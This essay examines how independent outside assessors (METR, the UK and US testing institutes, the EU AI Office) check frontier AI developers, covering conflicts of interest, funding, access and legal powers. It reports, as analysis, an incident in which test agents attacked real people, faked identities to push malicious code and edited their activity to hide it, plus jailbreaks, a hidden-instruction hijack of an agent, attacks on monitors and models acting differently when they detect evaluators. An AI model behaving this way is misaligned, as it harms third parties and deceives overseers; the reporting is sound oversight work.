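Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described METR as "an independent monitoring group". Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

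The first charge draws partly on METR's own disclosures. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges believes that rules for financial auditors would exclude many of the people involved. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

Gyges also traces financial links. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient once funded the organisation that METR split off from. METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had financed. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely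 to reach METR but acknowledges having no proof.

METR's published criticism is evidence that these ties have not made it a mouthpiece. It has called one Anthropic argument inadequate and another far from adequate, and it questioned whether Anthropic was still below its own threshold. But people who share friends, offices and training may make correlated errors, even if they are honest. Harsh reviews cannot rule this out, because reviewers can only criticise problems they notice.

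The free tokens are a smaller worry, at least when METR uses them to analyse Anthropic's data, because that is much like an auditor borrowing the client's computer. METR also uses tokens from developers for research and engineering, and those are closer to a donation. Gyges values METR's tokens in the millions of dollars.

Gyges contrasts METR's roughly 35 employees with the thousands at Anthropic. The November assessment took around 28 weeks of one person's time, far more than the few days Lundteigen estimates for a typical assessment of a plant before start-up. But METR first had to work out what to measure, whereas a plant assessor checks against a standard clause by clause.

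Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore proposes that outside investigators produce evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult judgements and tell a rigorous evaluator from one friendly to the developer.

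The November assessment fell short of that standard, though not by METR's choice. The redactions make it harder for outside scientists to check either Anthropic or METR. If METR had read the redacted evidence too leniently or with too much alarm, few people outside the two organisations could tell.

METR's own account of the four-company study gives considerable support to the objection Gyges treats as least important, that the developer can end the arrangement. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisor away after an unwelcome report. Anthropic has given up the right to veto what METR publishes, but METR's presence at the company still depends on Anthropic's consent.

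## Whether government testing institutes supply independent assessment

A government can test AI models without industry funding, and it can pass a law requiring developers to give its testers access. The United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union each have a public body that tests frontier models or can order tests. Only the European body has a legal right to access a model, while the other two, like METR, depend on the developer's consent.

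### The three bodies in late 2026

| | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Decision of the Commerce Secretary | The EU's AI Act |
| Budget | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very few, under an acting director | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
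| Agreements with developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Does not need them for access |
| Can a developer refuse access? | Yes | Yes | Not lawfully, once the Commission formally requires it |

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, called it the first state-backed organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. AISI has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before release, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it relies on the companies' goodwill, because no law compels them to share a model. That may change, because in October 2026 the government proposed a power to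 inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

The American center began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026. Around that time, a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at about an eighth of AISI's.

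In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A month later, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the security of government systems. The NSA's director decides which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

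The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a company. If the documents leave doubt about compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company that refuses access. The law does not require the AI Office to test each new model before release.

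Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI agreed in 2026 to share research with Australia's institute and announced joint work with Germany. Such cooperation can give a smaller institute better methods, but each institute still needs access to the models.

### Three tests, from 2024 to 2026

NIST lists a joint pre-release test by the American and British institutes, which examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period in autumn 2024. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get around its safeguards. The model solved about a third of the American institute's 40 hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model, but did better than the comparison models on the British institute's own set. In the American test, publicly known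 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, worked in most cases.

Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. Anthropic concluded that the model needed only the second of its safety levels, which was for models too weak to give serious help towards a catastrophe. The results do not contradict this, because a model with little knowledge useful to an attacker can be safe even with weak safeguards. But the institutes reported only the model's performance, and Anthropic alone judged whether that made it fit for release.

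OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The center had early access in July and kept testing after the release. OpenAI's engineers had at first considered the flaws useless to an attacker because of other defences, but the center combined them with hidden instructions that took over the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

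AISI began trying to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unpublished details of those safeguards and versions of the models that did not refuse requests, and let it switch off some of the safeguards. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, which led to technical fixes and changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies. This account comes from OpenAI, so it is better evidence that the institutes found real faults than that OpenAI fixed all of them.

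In April 2026 AISI published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. The model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. AISI also had it attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no defenders to notice the attack and respond, so the result does not show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

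Anthropic's own tests supported the same conclusion. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in real software. This is more direct evidence of possible real damage than AISI's results, which let readers compare the model with others. Anthropic had already limited access to selected organisations when AISI published its results, and AISI did not say whether that limit was strict enough.

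AISI also publishes combined results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. A government summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, noted that testers found some way past the safeguards of every system. However, finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request took several hours on a newer model, up from minutes on the previous generation. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that, before releasing their models, developers had fixed a large number of vulnerabilities found by AISI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Combined results like these are good evidence that the testing is useful, but they do not show whether any developer released a model with a serious fault that AISI had reported.

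Testing may also become harder. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) introduces a report that draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight would work as models improve, and what could weaken it. Oversight here includes auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents, so any decline would affect outside assessors as well as developers.

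### The agent that attacked real people during a British test

In July 2026 one of AISI's own tests went wrong. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an existing one in 122 runs using seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking, so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

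In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

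Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other 9 runs involved Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 in which AISI used that model. This fraction is not an estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, which hosted the project, and later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that its targets were real.

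The actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when a general security system flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the test as it ran, and AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It has since promised to monitor tests live, tighten network controls and check past tests for similar behaviour.

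AISI had no commercial reason to be careless. It described its settings as common practice in the field, and Anthropic's four incidents also happened in tests connected to the open internet, although that connection was a mistake. AISI was managed and paid separately from the developers, but it still shared an assumption with them. Correlated errors like this make a second assessor less useful.

Government testing institutes also need outside assessment. AISI investigated its own failure and called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". It also planned an independent review by METR, though the two were still discussing the scope. That review would be worth having because AISI has a reputation and future access to protect, even though it has no product to launch and did publish embarrassing details.

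### Testing a model and judging the developer's case

All three bodies would easily meet IEC's definition of an independent organisation, since their management and resources are separate from any developer's. But under IEC 61508 an assessor can also see all relevant information and is expected to recommend acceptance or rejection. The British and American institutes mostly work as evaluators. They attack safeguards and measure abilities, but they do not say in their published tests whether a developer's whole argument for releasing a model is sound.

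A complete assessment would cover questions that testing the model cannot answer. To judge the claim that safeguards prevent a biological attack, an assessor would need to know whether the classifiers run on all traffic and how quickly staff respond to a warning. No test of the ordinary product would have revealed Anthropic's 11-month gap on its contractor platforms.

The NSA's decision under the American order looks more like a judgement, but it settles only whether a model is capable enough at hacking for the government to ask for early access. A model can be a covered model whether its safeguards are good or bad. The NSA's director both leads the decision and helps to set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch a mistake. It proposes adding federally funded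 research centres that take no money from developers. These centres would be independent of the companies but hardly independent of the agencies that sponsor them.

The AI Office is in the best position to judge a developer's whole argument that a model's risks are acceptable. Developers who signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, must send the office a report making that argument. The office can question the report and ask for more documents. An official who reads the report critically is doing an assessor's work, even without running tests. The office has less testing experience than AISI, and in the international exercise on AI agents it ran tests that others had designed.

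An institute's advice can still lead a developer to fix a problem. OpenAI had good reason to correct a flaw that let attackers take over its customers' computers, and it did so without an order. A developer is much less certain to follow advice to delay a major launch by three months, because it would bear the cost and could ignore the advice under the British and American arrangements.

### The seven questions for the three bodies

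| Question | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages the assessor? | British ministers | The Commerce Department, with growing White House involvement | The European Commission |
| Who pays? | British taxpayers | American taxpayers | The EU budget |
| Who chose the assessor? | The government, but each developer decides whether to admit it | The government, but each developer decides whether to admit it | EU law |
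| What may they see? | Whatever the developer agrees to, sometimes including models with safeguards off | Whatever the developer agrees to | Documents and the model itself, if the Commission formally requires them |
| Who picks the methods? | AISI | CAISSI; other agencies develop the classified hacking tests | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Who controls publication? | AISI and the government, within any confidentiality terms | The administration, within any confidentiality terms | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
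| Can they stop a release? | No | No | They do not approve releases, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

AISI is more financially independent of developers than any private assessor. No developer can cut its budget or hire a more lenient institute the next year. But a developer can still withdraw access to its model, and AISI has little to test without frontier models. It therefore has some of the same reasons as METR to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

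AISI's staff may also have personal reasons to favor developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector, and some of these people may later want better-paid jobs at a developer. Waiting periods for embedded evaluators are meant to reduce the same risk.

Parliament is supposed to hold AISI to account, but one of its committees has had difficulty arranging a meeting with the institute. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting request and had then offered a date when members were away. In November the same committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published a report on gaps in British oversight. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists among them the lack of a legal right of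 access to models, of power to stop them, and of independent verification of safety claims.

### Political direction

A state institute is outside a developer's control but under a government's, and governments have their own reasons to prefer one result to another. The American center shows how quickly political direction can change. According to ABC News, a director hired in April 2026 lost the post within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there formally.

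A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some observers think the move could bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But an assessor whose director can be dismissed within days has less protection than a Boeing employee who acts for the FAA, because the law bars Boeing from punishing that employee for an unwelcome finding.

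Political control has already affected what the public learns. In June 2026, Hsiao relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the abilities of leading models (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, 2026). Senator Ted Budd's office released a letter asking for publication to resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, the White House settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests without immediately explaining how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). It then kept the framework from the public, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

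The center still publishes some work. NIST published guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks. In 2026 it also published findings on three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

There is a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model hacks into computers could help attackers. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the center will test models in classified environments. This lets officials compare a model's answers with weapons information that no private assessor may see. The risk of helping attackers would be a better reason to cut dangerous details from a report on an American model than to publish nothing, especially when the center can publish on Chinese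 models. The US government has been more open about car safety, where NHTSA shares its crash test data with the public.

### National champions and military customers

The choice of Chinese models fits the center's official duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center assesses American and foreign systems and the state of international competition. It must also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. The center therefore has a motive to avoid publishing a harsh finding about an American model, since that would give foreign regulators a reason to act against the model, though an official could still carry out both duties honestly.

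The British and European bodies face milder versions of this conflict. In 2025 the British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using their models in public services, so it hopes for help from companies whose models AISI tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as keeping the country in touch with the United States and China while calls for regulation grow. The EU AI Office is meant to encourage European AI as well as enforce the AI Act. It supervises the French developer Mistral, and France pressed for lighter rules on models like Mistral's during negotiations over the Act.

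Aviation once had the same problem, because American law required the FAA to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, after the crash of a ValuJet airliner. This removed one official reason for the FAA to favour the industry, though it did not prevent the later failures in its oversight of the 737 MAX.

Military use gives governments another interest in the models they test. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so one contract could equal 20 years of the center's budget. The executive order that created the NSA's role also directs officials to help government agencies, hospitals and local utilities use covered frontier models for cyber defence. The government is therefore testing products it wants to use soon. In Britain, defence science agencies work closely with AISI,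 according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

A government that plans to use the models is a second party in ISO/IEC's terms, like a carmaker that assesses its supplier. It can be a demanding assessor, because an army has good reason to find faults in software its soldiers will depend on. But it cares most about faults that would hurt it as a user. A military customer may see a model's refusal to help plan an attack as a defect, even though the public may see it as a safeguard. If the same government judges the safeguards, the public needs to know whether the government's interest as a customer or the public's interest guided the judgement.

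### What an aviation authority has that the institutes lack

No frontier model needs a regulator's finding of compliance before release, as an aircraft does, even in the EU. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is closer to American car regulation, under which the government acts only after sales have begun. Acting after release works better for a faulty steering motor than for a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

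An aviation authority also settles in advance which rules the design must meet and how the company will show that it meets them. AISI and CAISI choose tests and report scores, but there is no agreed list of passing scores. Without one, an official with the power to refuse a model would have to decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and a developer could reasonably call a refusal arbitrary.

An applicant for an aircraft type certificate must supply the evidence, and any gap in it delays approval. A frontier developer can withhold a document from AISI and still release its model on time, although this makes AISI's work harder. Nobody at AISI or CAISI has to sign a decision that the public could later examine, so if a tested model causes a disaster, the institute can truthfully say that it never called the model safe.

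Legislators could give a testing institute the powers it lacks much faster than the institute could hire people to use them. The FAA had too few experts and came to delegate most certification work to the manufacturers' own employees. CAISI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director, would probably have to rely on developers in the same way if Congress gave it the power to approve every frontier model.

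## The argument that outsiders lack the expertise and computing power

The scarcity of people who can judge a frontier model is also the basis of a broader argument for leaving the judgement to developers:

1. Judging a frontier model takes rare skills, a great deal of computing power and inside knowledge of how the developer built it.
2. Developers have most of all three.
3. An outside assessment will therefore be weaker or slower than the developer's own, or a formality in which the outsider repeats what the company says.

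Some people who want more outside scrutiny accept much of this argument. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to follow such a fast-moving technology. They still favor outside auditing, but conclude that private auditors should do most of it under public supervision.

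The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. An outsider who is worse at finding hazards than the developer can still find some that the developer missed, especially if they use different methods. Skill also does not guarantee an honest report, as the Gujarat audits showed.

A lack of expertise and computing power weakens the case for outside assessment more if the assessor has to take the developer's word for everything, as QinetiQ took BAE's. An assessor who cannot form a separate judgement can do little more than sign off on the developer's.

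### Whether anyone could do an audit in 2024

In 2024 the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised Anthropic for leaving safety decisions largely to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, and called for strong third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee replied that they knew of nobody who could currently perform such an audit. The employee wrote that, for the moment, the idea "feels to me like a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition", meaning an option that people wrongly imagine is available. Anthropic was funding new evaluators so that such audits would become possible.

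The employee pointed to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, in which METR asked people not to think that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. But METR's reasons had a lot to do with the developers. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to disclose its findings, and had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

Someone from METR then said that the organisation was short of staff and could not promise to evaluate every leading developer's models thoroughly at short notice. But they added that developers' willingness to share access and information was "a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise", especially for work that took less effort, such as going through a checklist of good practice or placing a METR employee inside a company.

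Anthropic was defending its policy and METR wanted more access, so both had an interest in the answer they gave. Later events mostly support METR. METR worked through a checklist with Anthropic in 2025 and moved staff into the company's offices in 2026, and both required Anthropic's agreement. But METR also grew in those two years, so limited access was probably not the only thing that had held it back.

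### Budgets, pay and the cost of one assessment

METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR had sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so it raised nearly five times what it had asked for. Donors may pay out commitments over several years, so the sum is not an annual budget.

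Governments have been less generous. DSIT, the British ministry that AISI belongs to, planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). IFP, an American think tank, puts the US center's operating budget at $15 million and considers that far too small for the center's duties. The Associated Press puts the budget at $10 million. FedScoop reported that Congressman Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment in July 2026 to raise the center's funding to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

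The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024. AISI's whole yearly budget is less than 2 percent of that. Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies offered a new British government laboratory credits and model access worth up to £200 million in October 2026. They could thus offer one outside project more than three times what AISI receives in a year.

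Pay is a particular difficulty. In an AISI advertisement on Jobs Radar, most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Anthropic stock worth $1 million gained $170,000 on its first day of trading, which is close to the top of that range. Before the recent commitments, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that fundraising limited METR's recruitment to some degree, especially given the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

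A single thorough assessment is still affordable. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year including overheads, the 28 weeks of work behind METR's November 2026 study would have cost about $270,000.

Running the model costs extra. AISI found that one attempt at an easier hacking challenge cost under $1, while an attempt at most of the hard ones cost up to $20 and at a few nearly $100. Longer tasks cost far more, because work that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens. At $5 per million tokens, an attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $5,000, so a test of 40 such tasks with 5 attempts at each would cost $1 million.

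That is more than the $600,000 for computing that Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists for July 2026. It is also at least a fifteenth of the American center's yearly budget and a little over 1 percent of AISI's. The sum is small beside OpenAI's $5 billion because an evaluator has to run the model but not train it. Money therefore limits how many models outsiders can examine, and how often, more than it limits whether they can examine one at all.

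### No upper limit for Claude Mythos 5

METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows a problem that money only partly solves. METR wanted to find an upper bound on the difficulty of the tasks the model could complete. An evaluator can be fairly confident that a model is not yet dangerous in some respect if it fails at tasks easier than the dangerous ones. But if the model succeeds at the hardest tasks available, nobody knows how much further its abilities extend.

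METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them about AI research. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a separate, more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. But it did too well overall for the 38 tasks to set an upper bound on its abilities.

METR still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this conclusion on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic. It wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. Anthropic could have supplied the information and allowed more time before release, but METR would have had to create the harder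 tasks or find someone else to do so.

Anthropic had a similar problem despite its much larger staff, because its clearest tests had stopped registering improvements. A lack of hard enough tests is therefore a weak reason to trust the developer's judgement over METR's.

A model's failures can also mislead an evaluator who stops the test too soon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models with larger token budgets for each task. About 8 percent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models could usually complete tasks that would take a skilled person about 14 hours, up from about 2. No model completed AISI's attack on a simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

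An evaluator with a small token budget may therefore report that a model cannot do something when it only ran out of tokens. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the error could grow while AISI's funding stays flat. AISI is looking for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so not every test will need more tokens.

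### What deeper access adds

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 could use a model only as an ordinary customer does. Researchers call this black-box access, because the auditor can send the model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. This access provides concrete evidence about the system, works for any kind of model and lets an auditor test situations that have not yet arisen.

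For Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that minimum is not enough. They distinguish two further kinds of access:

- **White-box access** covers the model's weights and internal calculations. An auditor can use it to mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer, or train the model further to bring out abilities that prompts did not reveal.
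- **Outside-the-box access** covers training methods, code, data, details of deployment and the results of internal tests. It lets an auditor scrutinise how the company developed the model and design tests for its likely weaknesses.

The argument rests mainly on what each kind of access allows evaluators to do, and less on how many faults auditors have found with each. But it explains why a skilled outsider can look incompetent. An evaluator who cannot train the model further may miss an ability that a less skilled employee of the developer would find quickly.

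Two small exercises in 2026 showed that outsiders given access to a developer's systems can find weaknesses the developer did not know about, even with far fewer people and far less computing power. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Later, METR reports, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several.

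Access to files alone would probably not have been enough. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor can get no more done with a million documents than with none. Auditors mainly need access to people. An engineer who can explain in ten minutes why the team changed a filter may save an outsider a week of reading, so outsiders can learn much of what the developers know if the developers let them ask.

### Judging an argument and building one

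An assessor does not have to repeat all the developer's work, just as the assessor of a chemical plant does not have to time how fast a valve operates. In its first review of a risk report, METR (2025) did not rerun Anthropic's tests, but its questions led Anthropic to correct an answer about training.

Showing that a safety argument fails is much easier than showing that it succeeds. One working attack disproves the claim that a monitoring system catches everything. Three weeks without a successful attack would prove very little, because a better attacker might succeed in four weeks. A small outside team can therefore credibly show that a safety argument fails with fairly few resources, while credibly confirming that it succeeds may take resources closer to the developer's own.

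An outside assessor has less work only if the developer has written down its safety argument, with the assumptions and the evidence for each step. Otherwise the assessor has to reconstruct the argument. Better safety arguments from developers would therefore reduce the expertise that outsiders need, although the arguments would still be hard to judge.

IEC 61508 requires assessors to be both competent and independent, so a company cannot sacrifice one for the other. But several people can share an assessment, so no one person needs all the expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit and hires specialists in fields such as biological weapons. Such a team could cover most of the roles on Chiodo's list with a small fraction of the number of people the developer employs.

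Aviation authorities use the manufacturer's engineers for their expertise but make the final decision themselves. The same arrangement would answer the argument that outsiders lack the expertise to assess frontier AI.

### Borrowed people, borrowed computers and security

Outsiders can get much of what they lack from elsewhere. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers and non-profit organisations to work with the American center. AISI takes people on secondment from other employers. Brundage and colleagues propose training graduate students and other academics as auditors, since many already have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

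Outside organizations also gain expertise by hiring people who have worked for developers. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and AISI lists experience at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the qualifications of its scientific leaders. They have the knowledge of how such companies work that, according to the first premise, outsiders lack. But they may still have friends at their former employers or own shares in them. Excluding everyone with such ties could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit while someone without a stake in the company leads it.

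Evaluators embedded at a developer may also lose some of their independence. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that putting auditors among a developer's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". No study has measured how quickly this happens in AI companies, but it is a plausible risk of relying on access to staff.

Free computing power creates a different dependence. Barnes listed the free model access that METR receives for research as one of its conflicting incentives. She wrote that METR was also open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out donations from employees of frontier developers, which removes that conflict. The free access is harder to give up because METR's work depends on using the newest models.

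The British biosecurity laboratory will have a similar mix of support. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the total as up to £300 million, so as much as two-thirds could come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The laboratory is meant to protect the country against biological threats, and it does not decide whether either company's models are safe. But if a government financed its testing institute this way, a developer could reduce the institute's computing power after an unwelcome finding. A government could avoid this by paying for the computing power itself, or by making developers supply it on terms they could not change.

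AI assistants can also save expert time. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely. But the most capable assistants come from the companies under review, and a model may miss the same faults in its developer's work that the developer's staff miss. A rival company's model would probably share fewer of these blind spots, though it might still share some.

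Security is the objection that developers have the most reason to raise. Every outsider who holds a model's weights or a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

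Keeping outsiders away would not keep the secrets safe, because developers have security failures of their own. Contractors, for example, gained unauthorised access to several Anthropic models. Developers can also share material without sending it anywhere. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises, or receive summaries written by an AI system. This protects the secrets better, but it makes the auditor more dependent on the developer's offices, computers and goodwill. A small organisation such as METR cannot easily maximise both security and independence.

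### What contracts and money cannot fix

Most of the obstacles have fairly clear causes, and developers share only some of them:

| Obstacle for outsiders | Main cause | Does the developer face it too? |
|---|---|---|
| They see only prompts and answers | The access agreement | No |
| They have too little time before release | The access agreement and the launch date | Yes, but it can move the date |
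| They cannot hire enough specialists | Funding, and a small pool of experts | To a lesser degree |
| They cannot afford long tests | Funding | Hardly |
| Their tasks are too easy to set an upper bound | Partly funding, partly missing science | Yes |
| The model may behave differently in a test | Missing science | Yes |

In August 2026, researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers to apparent employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to detect.

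If anything, this could put a developer's own staff at a slight disadvantage, since the models were most careful with them. But outsiders have no solution either. Chiodo wants to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said.

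Better contracts and larger budgets would therefore close much of the gap between outsiders and developers, although the shortage of specialists would take years to overcome. They would not solve the problem of measuring the limits of a model that passes every test. A developer that cannot measure those limits has no better claim than an outsider to judge the model safe.

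## Laws and agreements that call for outside assessment

Even a skilled and well-funded outsider has little to assess if the developer will not sign an access agreement. Legislators can require developers to give access, but so far they have done so only in part. As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires an outside assessor to accept a developer's safety argument before the developer releases a model. The EU's rules call for outside tests, with exceptions, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and members of Congress have proposed stronger rules.

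### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

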